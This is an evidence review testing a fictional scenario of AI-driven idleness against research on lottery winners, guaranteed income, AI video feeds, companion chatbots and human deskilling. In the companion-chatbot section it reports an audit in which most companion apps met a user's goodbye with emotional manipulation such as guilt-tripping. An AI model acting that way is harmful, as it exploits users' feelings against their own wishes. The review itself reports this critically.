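Surveys of people who win a fortune or retire early can mislead, because these people may differ from everyone else to begin with. Economists avoid this problem by studying people who receive money at random. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) used data on about 200,000 players in three Swedish lotteries. It compared only players who had the same chance of each prize, for example because they held the same number of tickets in the same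 draw, so luck alone decided who won more. It then used Swedish registers to track each player's earnings for up to ten years.

*How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used US tax records to follow 90,731 working-age people who had won at least $30,000 in a state lottery. It compared each year's winners with people who won later. Before the first group won, the two groups' earnings had changed at similar rates, so the prize probably caused the gap that opened afterwards.

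The closest test of the scenario's policy is a trial by the research organisation OpenResearch, reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024). The trial followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, with household incomes averaging about $29,900. It randomly selected 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month, with no conditions, for three years from November 2020 to October 2023. The other 2,000 received $50 a month. President Vance's UBI in the story also pays $1,000 a month, before any extra for children.

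| Study | Money | Effect on paid work | Effect on new ventures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cesarini and colleagues | For each $140,000 won | Hours fell by 1.3 a week, and the share of people working fell by 2 percentage points | Income from self-employment fell by 7.7% |
| Golosov and colleagues | For each $100,000 won | The share of winners with a job fell by 3.7 points | More people started very small businesses, but no more started larger ones |
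| Vivalt and colleagues | $1,000 a month for three years | Hours fell by 1.4 a week, and the share of people working fell by about 4 points | More people planned a business, but there was no clear rise in the number who started one |

In all three cases, people who received free money worked less, but most kept working. The reduction in Sweden appeared almost immediately and lasted more than ten years, so it wasn't just a temporary break.

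The American lottery result is compatible with the millionaires who kept their jobs, because the effect of each dollar shrinks as prizes grow. Winners of up to $300,000 cut their yearly earnings by more than $5.50 for each $100 they won, while winners of more than $1 million cut theirs by less than $1. The average fall in employment of 3.7 points per $100,000 therefore doesn't apply to large prizes, or $3 million would be enough to leave nobody at work. That average also reflects fairly modest sums, since the median winner gained only about $44,000 after tax.

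Golosov and colleagues also converted the prizes into a yearly income, as if each winner had spread the money over the rest of their life. On average, each extra dollar of this income reduced a household's earnings by 52 cents. At that rate, a permanent $12,000 a year would cut the average winner's earnings by about $6,000, or a little under a fifth. Households in the top quarter of incomes earned 67 cents less for each extra dollar and those in the bottom quarter 31 cents less, although poorer winners were more likely to stop working.

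Participants in the OpenResearch trial were poor, and their households' other income fell by about 29 cents for every dollar they received. They knew the payments would end after three years, which made quitting a decent job risky. The effect on work grew during the trial, then shrank somewhat near the end, when recipients began looking harder for jobs. A payment for life might well have had a larger effect.

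Smaller trials have given a different impression. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review published by the American Enterprise Institute, counted at least 122 such pilots in the United States between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 that assigned people at random and published results on employment, the payments raised the share of people with jobs by an average of 0.8 points. But only four of those 30 gave payments to 500 people or more, and a small trial can easily miss an effect of a few points or find one by chance. Many pilots also paid less than OpenResearch did, or for a shorter time. I would — 

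for these reasons — give more weight to the OpenResearch result.

### What people did with the time

A fall of an hour or two a week in paid work is weak evidence about ambition, since people might use the time for something harder than their jobs. The OpenResearch trial is the best source on how they use it, because participants recorded whole days in a phone app. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure and some on travel and other activities. They spent no more time than the control group on childcare, exercise or self-improvement, and the researchers could rule out even small increases.

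Vivalt and colleagues also found no significant effect on degrees earned. Recipients in their twenties may have studied a little more, but older ones, if anything, studied less. Recipients didn't find better jobs, though they could afford to be choosier. Their wellbeing rose in the first year and then returned to the control group's level.

Recipients became more willing to take financial risks, more of them had an idea for a business, and they thought they were more likely to start one within five years. The share who started one rose too little to distinguish from chance, although the gap was widening in the third year and the data are compatible with a rise of up to 2.6 percentage points. The businesses were small. Some people began printing T-shirts, and others bought a vending machine for their apartment block.

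For each $100,000 they won, American lottery winners became half a percentage point more likely to leave a job for self-employment that brought in $15,000 a year or less, an increase of about 14%. Their chance of moving into more profitable self-employment didn't change. Golosov and colleagues think many of these people wanted to be their own boss and were willing to earn less to do it. Winners who remained employees also moved more often to firms that paid less, presumably for nicer conditions. Swedish winners were no more likely than usual to change employer or occupation.

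These are the only results here that measure striving itself, and they measure it crudely, by degrees, business plans and time spent on self-improvement. None of the three teams asked whether people took up a scientific problem or joined an effort that would outlast them. Within those limits, the results slightly support the scenario. People with a little more freedom mostly rested, and few of their larger plans progressed during the studies. But Miller's *New Research*, a summary of papers from the same trial, describes some evidence that recipients saw work as more important than the control group did.

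An average is also very weak evidence about the people on whom ambition in this sense depends. Only about a fifth of the participants in the OpenResearch trial had a bachelor's degree, and lottery winners earned about as much as the typical American taxpayer. If free time let one recipient in ten thousand do something remarkable, a trial with a thousand recipients would almost certainly miss it. Charles Darwin, who lived on family money, and Henry Cavendish, who measured the density of the Earth and was among the richest men in England, both worked without needing a wage. These two examples don't show how often free time leads to such work, because the many gentlemen of their time who hunted and played cards have been forgotten.

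### When nobody else works either

Almost everyone in these studies lives among people with jobs. A lottery winner who quits has to explain the decision to others, has nobody to meet for lunch on weekdays, and watches friends win promotions. Some of the 85–89% may have kept working for reasons like these, which would disappear in a society where nobody works. Chan and colleagues accept that this is probably the greatest weakness of their evidence, since all of it comes from societies with an industrial-era view of work.

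British research has found that unemployment does less psychological harm to people whose partner, household or region is also out of work. The shame of being idle makes unemployed people miserable, but it probably also pushes some of them to try things. If that shame fades once everyone is idle, people could become both more comfortable and less active, roughly as the stagnation scenario describes.

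In the early 1930s, Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where nearly everyone was out of work after the textile factory closed. The villagers had far more free time but did less with it than before. Loans from the village library fell by about half, even though it had stopped charging for them, and men took noticeably longer to walk down the main street. This counts against the idea that people freed from work will take up intellectual pursuits. But the villagers were also poor and worried, and some went hungry, so Fryer's explanation fits them at least as well as Jahoda's. A community with little work but plenty of money would be a much better test, but nobody has found one.

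### Calhoun's mice

People who think abundance destroys the will to live often cite a mouse colony described in *Death Squared* (1973) by John B. Calhoun, who studied animal behaviour at the US National Institute of Mental Health. In July 1968 he put four pairs of mice into a metal pen about two and a half metres square, which he called Universe 25. It had unlimited food and water, no predators, very little disease, and nest boxes for 3,840 mice.

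At first the population doubled every 55 days. After it reached 620, on day 315, it doubled only every 145 days. It peaked on day 560 at 2,200, well below the number the nest boxes could hold. The last mouse to survive infancy was born around day 600, and the colony then aged and died out.

By that time its social life had collapsed. Males without a territory gathered in the middle of the floor and attacked each other. Mothers abandoned their young or drove them out too early. Some males, which Calhoun called "the beautiful ones", never fought or courted, and spent their time eating, sleeping and grooming their unmarked fur. They come up in discussions of people who watch videos all day and have no children.

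But Calhoun's mice had unlimited food from the first day, and for most of the first year they bred about as fast as mice can. Then the pen became crowded. At the peak there were over 300 mice for each square metre of floor, though they also used the walls. Calhoun blamed the crowding and the lack of any way out. Surplus young mice in the wild leave or die, but in the pen they survived and stayed. There were far more of them than places in the social order, and the constant conflict wrecked courtship and the care of the young. To show that abundance was to blame, he would have needed a second colony with the same food and somewhere to go.

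A colleague of Calhoun's moved some of the mice to roomy new quarters, but they still failed to breed normally or form an ordinary mouse society, because they had grown up in chaos and never learned how. This is a reason to worry about any generation that fails to learn something important from the one before, but it isn't evidence that being provided for destroys ambition. Calhoun's colony was also overcrowded, whereas people in the go-gently world live apart, each with a screen, and there are fewer of them every year.

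### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes made the most famous forecast of a life without much work. He predicted that in a hundred years the rich countries would be four to eight times as well off, and that people would need to work perhaps fifteen hours a week, mostly to satisfy an old habit. The forecast was wrong, at least about the hours. Keynes thought humanity's real problem would be filling the rest of the time, and he feared something like a collective nervous breakdown while people got used to it.

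The growth arrived roughly as Keynes predicted, but the fifteen-hour week didn't. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind in July, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) called the prediction about working hours "quite wrong" and noted that even Germans work 30 hours a week or slightly more. He thinks people took much of their extra leisure in one block at the end of life, working hard while they're young and then having a long and fairly healthy retirement.

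Keynes also underestimated how much people would want. He knew they might never satisfy their desire to be ahead of others, but he expected them to satisfy their other desires soon. He also gave too little weight to the effects of rising wages. As people grow richer they want more free time, but each free hour costs them more in lost pay. These effects worked against each other over the twentieth century, and working hours fell much less than he had expected.

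His mistake is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. In the go-gently scenario, people receive income without working while the market value of an hour of human work collapses, so both effects push them towards working less. The lottery studies, in which winners did cut back on work, are a better guide than the last hundred years because a prize makes people richer without raising their wages.

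### Too much purpose

Cowen doesn't expect idleness any time soon. He thinks powerful AI will force people to rebuild nearly every institution, including companies, universities, charities, film studios and governments, and that this will be the most ambitious task humanity has ever taken on. He expects people to be "drenched in meaning", to the point of exhaustion. He says AI has made him busier, because there is so much to gain from learning to use it now and so much to lose by falling behind, and he thinks an 18-year-old has even more reason to hurry. He expects many new jobs in gathering data for AI, taking part in experiments and helping other countries adopt the technology. He thinks leisure will increase eventually, but at 64 he doubts he'll live to see it unless AI lengthens his life.

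The argument is a useful corrective to stories in which people become idle as soon as AI is invented. Americans took forty years to make good use of electricity, and although Cowen expects AI to spread faster than that, he thinks it absurd to expect this within a year or two. If he's right, the scenario has people giving up just when there is most to do.

Cowen's case, however, depends on people still being needed. He rejects the idea of mass unemployment, but this scenario begins with it. If AI agents can rebuild a charity or a ministry better than its staff can, the staff may not be needed. Cowen's partial answer is that people will insist on settling some matters themselves, such as who has the right to govern, even when machines could argue the point better. That seems plausible for politics but much less so for redesigning a payroll department. His examples of people with too much to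 do are also mostly himself, the staff of AI companies and a 15-year-old founder, who are not the people most likely to settle into comfort.

The rebuilding will also end, and Cowen allows that a life of playing the flute and petting sheep might arrive in the very distant future. Even in the busy decades he expects before then, people could wear themselves out and still leave physics to AI. He expects AI's superior knowledge to make intellectual careers less rewarding, so far fewer people will pursue them, while looks, charisma and meeting in person will matter more.

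## Could AI-made entertainment and companionship absorb most people's time?

Recipients in the OpenResearch trial spent most of their extra free time on leisure, but they gained only an hour or two a week. People in the go-gently story have whole days free, and by 2035 most of them spend those days on a single product. The scenario therefore depends on AI-made entertainment being far more absorbing than anything people watch now, for nearly everyone and for years.

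### How a generative feed would work

TikTok, YouTube and Instagram estimate how long a user would watch each of many uploaded clips, then show the ones with the highest estimates. A generative feed like OpenConnection would use the viewer's history to produce a video with the subject, faces and pace most likely to keep them watching, then adjust the next video based on when they swiped away.

Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues expect such a feed to spread in steps. When a few members of an interest group join, their viewing data improves the clips for the rest of the group, and more members join. Each new user is therefore worth more to OpenConnection than to a network that only chooses clips.

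If a feed can generate new clips as well as show existing ones, its best clip will be at least as gripping as the best existing one. But the improvement may be small. People have already uploaded billions of videos, and the most gripping of these for a given viewer may be nearly as gripping as anything a machine could produce. New clips are also harder to judge. TikTok can usually draw on many other viewers' reactions before it shows someone a clip, but a clip made for one person has no track record. Generating a video also costs far more than sending out a stored one.

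### What gulls can and can't tell us

People who expect AI-made clips to overpower ordinary pleasures often call them superstimuli. A superstimulus is an artificial object that exaggerates the features an animal responds to, and so gets a stronger response than the natural object. The biologist Niko Tinbergen made the idea famous. Newly hatched herring gulls peck at a parent's bill to get food, and around 1950 he and Albert Perdeck found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Some birds even try to sit on a giant artificial egg rather than their own.

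These experiments show that an evolved preference can keep growing as a stimulus is exaggerated beyond anything an animal would meet in nature. That probably applies to people too, which makes the scenario's feed more believable. But Tinbergen measured a single reflex over a short time, so he didn't show that an exaggerated stimulus would occupy an animal for life.

Sweets and fast food are probably the most familiar human example. They have helped make a lot of people heavier, but hardly anyone spends most of the day eating, because eating makes people full. The scenario requires that watching videos has no equivalent of fullness, and evidence from gulls can't show whether that is true.

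### The forecasts for 2026

Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues were right that a product like OpenConnection was coming, but their story introduces it a season late. OpenAI and Meta both launched feeds of AI-made video in the autumn of 2025. On OpenAI's Sora app, people could generate a short video from a description, share it, put themselves in it or remix other people's videos. According to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs*, the app had 100,000 downloads on its first day, although users needed an invitation, and then reached a million, reportedly faster than ChatGPT.

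The scenario has nearly one teenager in six using OpenConnection or a copycat by May 2026, which would be about three and a half million teenagers in the United States. Sora, the best-known real network of this kind, had about 3.3 million downloads from people of all ages in its best month, November 2025, and about 1.1 million in February, according to EcomCrew's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Six Months After Its Viral Launch*. EcomCrew is a site for online sellers, so these figures deserve some caution, but Neowin also found that the app had left the American top 100 by January. In March OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app had alarmed Hollywood, as AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) recalled, but computing power seems to have mattered more. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) said the app used a great deal of it when every leading AI company was short.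 *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* put the closing date at 26 April, just before the month in which the scenario has these networks thriving.

Meta's feed, Vibes, did survive. eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026) reported that Meta began testing it as a separate app in February 2026. Meta also announced that the amount of content people generated in its AI app had tripled in a year. Social Media Today called this a little misleading, since users had no easy way to make such videos before Vibes arrived. In August, Creative Bloq's *Forget Instagram, Meta's new social media app swaps photos and reels* still listed Vibes among Meta's experiments, next to a new feed of AI-made mini-games called Pocket. None of these reports gives a number of users for Vibes, so we can't quite rule out a share of one teenager in six, but it looks very unlikely.

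Neither company really tried the mechanism, so their results don't show that it fails. Both apps relied on people to think up the videos and then chose which ones to show, much as TikTok does, rather than making a new clip for each viewer based on what that viewer had just watched. The technology analyst Ben Thompson wrote in Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* that he soon tired of his Sora feed but found Vibes compelling because, he thought, it was built for the 90% of people who only watch. OpenConnection is built for the same 90%, but its computing bill would have been much larger than Sora's, at least until generating video becomes cheap.

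The other forecast was that teenagers would spend 10% more time on social media by the summer of 2026 than they had in 2025, and young adults 5% more. This is hard to check. Cox (2026), in *A Digital Divide in American Adolescence*, surveyed 782 American teenagers in January and February and found that those who used social media daily spent 2.8 hours a day on it. Gallup's figure for 2023, in *Teens Spend Average of 4.8 Hours on Social Media Per Day*, was 4.8 hours. The gap probably comes from the questions rather than a real drop of two hours a day, since Gallup asked about seven platforms, including YouTube. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, avoids relying on memory by tracking children's devices, but *Children’s Passive Online Measurement* (2026) used different methods from the previous year's study and warns readers not to compare the two.

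Other sources at least cover more than one date. S&P Global (2025) surveyed American adults, and Apptopia's *Americans’ Social App Usage Is Up. Its Share of Screen Is not* used a panel of American phones. Internet Matters' *Children’s Wellbeing in a Digital World* (2026) covers British children. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) draws on interviews in which about 6,100 people recounted everything they had done the day before.

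| Source | People | What they spent time on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global | US adults | Social media | From 2.7 hours a day in 2023 to 2.4 in 2025 |
| S&P Global | US adults in Generation Z | Social media | From 4.5 hours a day in 2023 to 5.1 in 2025 |
| Apptopia | US phone users | Social media apps | Up 5.5% in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Internet Matters | UK children | Everything online | From 16 hours a week in 2022 to 23 in 2026 |
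| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Americans aged 15 and over | Games and leisure computer use, including social media | From 25 minutes a day in 2015 to 37 in 2025 |

Young people's hours are rising, so the forecast for teenagers could be roughly right. But the British children's total grew by about 9% a year over a period that mostly preceded Sora, so another rise of that size would be weak evidence of an effect from AI feeds. Apptopia also found that the combined share of social media time spent on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and X stayed between 72% and 76% from January 2023 to July 2026. If a new AI network had been drawing people away from them, that share should have fallen.

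### How much of it do people want?

People could spend their time on an absorbing product because they enjoy it, because they can't stop, or because everyone else uses it. Economists have run good experiments on the last two reasons.

For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song recruited about 2,000 American adults who let an app record their phone use. They offered a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers over about three weeks. The group cut their use by 39%, or nearly an hour a day, and kept using the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that much of the use was habit. Another random group was not paid to cut down but was given a tool for setting their own daily limits. They used it, and their time on the apps fell by 16%. People with no trouble controlling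 themselves would have had little reason to set a limit. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

That's a large share, but on this estimate people would have chosen to spend more than two-thirds of the time anyway. A more gripping feed could increase both the time people choose to spend and the time they don't, though the experiment can't show by how much. A simple tool did help people who wanted to cut down.

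In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth studied the pressure to use an app because everyone else does. They asked more than a thousand American college students how much money they would need to give up an app for four weeks, with a real chance of having to do it. On average, the students wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if other students stayed. But they would have paid $28 to leave TikTok and $10 to leave Instagram if everyone at their university left too. By this measure, about two-thirds of TikTok's active users would have been better off if it hadn't existed.

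So an app can take hours a day from people who wish nobody had invented it. This makes the go-gently world more plausible, because people could end up there without loving OpenConnection. But these students stay on TikTok because other students are there. Teenagers mostly use TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat for fun and connection, according to Pew Research Center's *Teens’ Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat* (2026). A feed made by machines for one viewer offers much less connection, and deleting it wouldn't cut anyone off from their friends' gossip. The trap would therefore tend to protect the old networks against an AI rival at first, and would help the rival only once whole groups of friends had moved.

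Video games offer some evidence on whether better entertainment draws people away from work. Between 2000 and 2015, yearly hours of paid work fell by 12% among American men aged 21 to 30 and by 8% among those aged 31 to 55. *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils, Charles and Hurst, 2017) uses time diaries to estimate how much more people normally play when they have more free time. Young men's gaming had grown by much more than that, and the paper attributes the excess to better games. It estimates that this improvement would have lowered young men's working hours by 1.5% to 3%, or 38% to 79% of the difference between the two groups' declines.

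The calculation is ingenious but fairly indirect. Access to better games wasn't randomly assigned, and young men with poor job prospects may have had other reasons to take up gaming. Even the upper estimate is small compared with the scenario's figure. Games improved enormously over this period, but these estimates suggest they reduced young men's working hours by at most 3%. In the scenario, however, machines take people's jobs first, so entertainment doesn't have to draw them away from work.

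### AI companions

In the story, OpenConnection also begins supplying friends and lovers in 2027. Their real counterparts are AI companions such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI, which are chatbots that people talk to for company or romance.

Few people use AI companions much so far. In Cox's survey, no more than 11% of teenagers had ever used AI for companionship. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) found that about 12% of British adults who use AI use it for conversation. Just over half of adults use AI, so that is about one adult in fifteen. Ofcom also tracked children aged 8 to 14 and found that 2% opened Character.AI during a four-week period, and 2% opened a similar service called PolyBuzz. Those who opened Character.AI spent an average of about three hours on it over the four weeks, while YouTube's users averaged 52 minutes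 a day. Ofcom couldn't count the chatbots built into apps like Snapchat, so the true figures are higher. Some children also use these services much more than average. One 13-year-old girl opened PolyBuzz 32 times in a day, for a total of an hour and 38 minutes.

In the story, 22% of teenagers aged 14 to 17 have no close human friends by the summer of 2027. According to Cox, the real figure for teenagers aged 13 to 17 was 2% in early 2026, and 60% had at least four. The share with none would have to rise elevenfold in about eighteen months to match the story. Teenagers may have friends without seeing much of them, though, since 44% met friends outside school no more than once or twice a month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics survey also found that the average American spent 35 minutes a day socialising in 2025, down from 41 minutes in 2015. Companion apps are too new and too little used to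 have caused much of that decline.

The best trials of whether AI companions make people lonelier have had fairly undramatic results. In the largest, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks, randomly assigning them to type or speak to it and to have different kinds of conversation. Talking about personal matters made people slightly lonelier but tended to leave them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than open-ended conversation did. Voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence at first, but the benefit shrank among heavy users. Overall, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may simply have talked more.

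*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) avoids part of this problem because it had a group without a chatbot. It assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika every day for three weeks or to play word games. Replika had no overall effect on their social lives. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that this result is hard to reconcile with the view that companions are addictive by nature. However, people who sign up for a trial and are given a chatbot by chance are not the people most likely to fall in love with one.

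*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active Character.AI users, who had chosen to use a companion, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. This fits the worry behind the scenario, but users weren't randomly assigned companions, so the survey can't show that the companions caused the isolation. About a quarter of those reached again (108 people) had stopped using chatbots altogether, which fits the scenario badly because it shows that some active users do give them up. People who didn't answer the second survey may have lost interest even sooner.

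Companies try to keep their users. An audit described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* found that five of six major companion apps responded to a goodbye with emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. These tactics kept people in the conversation longer.

Lawsuits can limit how much people use AI companions. In late 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters after families sued it over the deaths of teenage users. Adults can still use companions, but this suggests that legal trouble can make a company lose a whole group of users. In the story, ShutAI ignores the courts.

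### Boredom, taste and backlash

Sora's downloads fell by two-thirds in three months, apparently because the novelty wore off. A generative feed like the one in the scenario might hold people's interest longer than Sora did, because it could detect when a viewer was getting bored and change the material. But people can tire of a whole activity, however varied it is, and nobody has yet followed users of a truly adaptive feed long enough to see whether they do.

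Many people also say they prefer things that other people have made. In a 2023 study led by Lucas Bellaiche, people saw AI-made pictures randomly labelled as the work of a human or an AI. They liked the pictures more, and found them more profound, when the label credited a human. But when Brian Porter and Edouard Machery gave non-experts unlabelled poems in 2024, the readers couldn't reliably tell AI poems from those of famous poets, and on average rated the AI poems higher. The preference seems to depend on believing that a person was involved. It could protect novelists and musicians with a following, but it probably does little for people who make the anonymous clips that fill most of a feed, since few viewers know or care who made them.

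Two-thirds of British adults online told Ofcom that they sometimes spend too long on their devices, and 40% said this happens most days. The share who think the benefits of being online outweigh the risks fell from 72% to 59% in a year, though a change in Ofcom's methods may explain some of the drop. Some people it interviewed had deleted apps or begun leaving their phones at home. Yet 89% still used social media, which is about what one would expect if poor self-control accounts for a third of that use.

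Schools and governments have also begun to act. In Cox's survey, 39% of American teenagers said their school restricted phones for the entire day, and since December 2025 Australia has required the main social networks to keep out children under 16. These rules mostly cover children, but most of the idle people in the scenario's 2035 are adults. The adults who were heavy users as teenagers may also come disproportionately from homes where the parents lack a degree. Among girls from such homes, 49% spent three hours or more a day on social media and 40% had tried to cut down, compared with 36% and 58% of girls with college-educated parents. If that pattern lasted, a feed could absorb a large part of society and leave another part comparatively free.

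### Most people, most of the day

Americans aged 15 and over, including those without jobs, averaged 5.2 hours of leisure and 3.0 hours of paid work a day in 2025, counting weekends, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If machines did all the paid work and OpenConnection filled the freed hours and all existing leisure, it would take up 8.2 hours a day, a little over half of people's waking time. To take up most of the waking day, it would therefore need nearly all the time people now spend on sport, reading and each other, as well as the time they spend on other screens. It could gain more hours if robots did the housework.

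Hours online also overstate how much of people's lives feeds take up. Apptopia's users spent 2.91 hours a day on social media apps in March 2026, while the time-use survey found only 37 minutes a day for games and leisure computer use combined. The samples differ, but much of the gap is probably because the survey counts only a person's main activity, and people scroll while they watch television, eat, or wait for a bus.

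Some people already come close to this scenario without AI-made clips. Among children aged 8 to 14 in Ofcom's data, the quarter who spent the most time online averaged 6 hours and 42 minutes a day, excluding games consoles, while the quarter who spent the least averaged 51 minutes. Both groups had the same apps available. A better feed would presumably increase the heavy users' hours first, but the scenario would also have to draw in the light users, and nothing in 2026 suggests that AI-made video is attracting them.

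The evidence therefore suggests that many people will spend several hours a day on AI entertainment, and that a sizeable minority will spend most of their free time on it, but not that most people will spend most of the day on it. That could change if someone builds an adaptive feed, which Sora and Vibes were not, and offers it to people without jobs. Television is the closest thing to a precedent. It has been in nearly every American home for more than sixty years, and the average person watches 2.6 hours a day, which is half of their leisure time.

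## What happens to human skill and discovery when AI does the hard work?

Someone who watches television for two or three hours a day still has time to study engineering, but may see little point if machines already do all the engineering. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, worries about what he calls enfeeblement, in which people lose the knowledge and skill to run their civilisation because machines run it for them.

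### Why anyone learns difficult things

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that AI could stop people from passing knowledge on to the next generation. Books can store knowledge but can't apply it, so people have always had to spend years learning to do things like run power stations. Russell estimates that they have spent about a trillion person-years on teaching and learning. They had a practical reason to do so, because without engineers and doctors everyone would soon be cold and ill. A machine that can apply knowledge as well as store it removes that reason. If one generation then doesn't bother to learn, it has nothing to teach the next, and Russell thinks this would be very hard to reverse. He compares the outcome to an endless cruise on a ship run by machines, and mentions *Wall-E*.

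This kind of stagnation could happen even in a society without addictive apps, if many people reasonably decide that ten years of training isn't worth it.

Russell assumes, though, that people learn mainly because somebody has to. That's probably true of tax law, but not of Latin or the violin. A few thousand enthusiasts in each field might be enough to keep its knowledge alive, but sewage treatment might not attract that many. He may also be too pessimistic about reversing the loss. A machine that can run a power station can presumably teach people to run it. As long as the machines keep working and their owners let them teach, a generation that wanted the skills back could probably relearn them.

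In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, the philosopher Rousse (2026) argues that people are most at risk of losing the capacity to care about anything, and that Russell has misidentified the main risk. By "care" he means finding that some things matter and getting involved with them, rather than affection or kindness. He points out that drug cartels care about their business in this sense. He breaks care down into four skills, all of which fade without practice.

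- Receptivity is the ability to be struck by something unexpected. An app that sorts every choice in advance leaves fewer chances for this.
- Articulation means turning a vague unease into words that other people can act on. One of Rousse's examples is the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped women organise against it. People whose AI drafts all their arguments get little practice at this.
- Commitment under uncertainty means staking oneself on a project or a person without any guarantee. An AI that always recommends the safest option may train people out of it.
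- Coordination means making requests and promises, keeping them, and repairing things when they go wrong. AI agents could take over much of this.

If Rousse is right, having machines that can teach people won't help, because nobody will ask them to. That would be a better explanation than lost skill for why people stop striving in the go-gently story. But he gives examples and no measurements, and it isn't obvious that people who hand over one kind of effort stop caring about everything else. Parents who have a washing machine, for example, don't seem to care less about their children.

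*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, describes how enfeeblement could reinforce itself. Each decision to hand a task to AI is sensible on its own. But people get worse at the tasks they hand over, so they hand over more, and they also get worse at noticing when the AI's advice is bad. Companies hand over tasks too, because their competitors do. Grey and Segerie think society might eventually reach a point where it could no longer manage without AI, even if everyone saw the danger.

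Such a loop wipes out nearly all of people's skill only if each loss causes another at least as large. In a weaker loop, losing one unit of skill might make people rely on AI enough to lose another half a unit, then a quarter, and so on, and the total loss would level off at two units. Calculators seem to have produced a weak loop, since people got slower at long division but kept their other mathematical skills. Grey and Segerie don't estimate how strong the loop would be for AI, so the best evidence comes from people who used AI and then had to do without it.

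### Doctors before and after AI

Doctors who perform colonoscopies are useful subjects for studying how AI affects skill because they do many of these procedures and record what they find. They guide a camera through the bowel, looking for growths that might turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors' unaided work suffers once they are used to AI. In that study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked back at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland had done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 done in the three months before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% of the 648 done in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the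 two periods, or something else may have changed, but if AI was the cause, it reduced the doctors' unaided detection rate by about a fifth within a few months.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The less experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 31.9% of colonoscopies before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. For the experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. The last figure did not differ significantly from the first in either group.

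Pedersen and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients while Budzyń's team measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If AI makes doctors less watchful but the effect wears off once they stop using it, both results make sense. But the Norwegian trial wasn't large enough to rule out lasting harm. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

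AI may help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had AI early in their training later did better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

### People who learn with AI

Budzyń's doctors already knew their job. Russell is more concerned about people who never learn one, and the evidence for that is stronger.

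*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes a randomised trial in which about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics, some of them with GPT-4 as a tutor. Those with the tutor did 48% better on the practice problems. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial in which Shen and Tamkin randomly gave AI to some of 52 software developers during a learning task. The AI did not save them a significant amount of time. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 programming students who had AI help with 26 who had none.

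*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) also measured how easily people give up, in three randomised online experiments with 1,222 American adults. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which disappeared without warning for the last three problems. Anyone could skip a problem without penalty, so the skip rate is a rough measure of persistence.

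| Trial | People whose results counted | After working with AI, compared with people who had none |
|---|---|---|
| School trial in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* | About 1,000 students | Scored 17% lower in an exam |
| Shen and Tamkin, in *When the Scaffold Stays On* | 52 developers | Scored 17% lower in a test |
| *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* | 55 students | 48% could accurately recall a line of their own code straight afterwards, against 85% |
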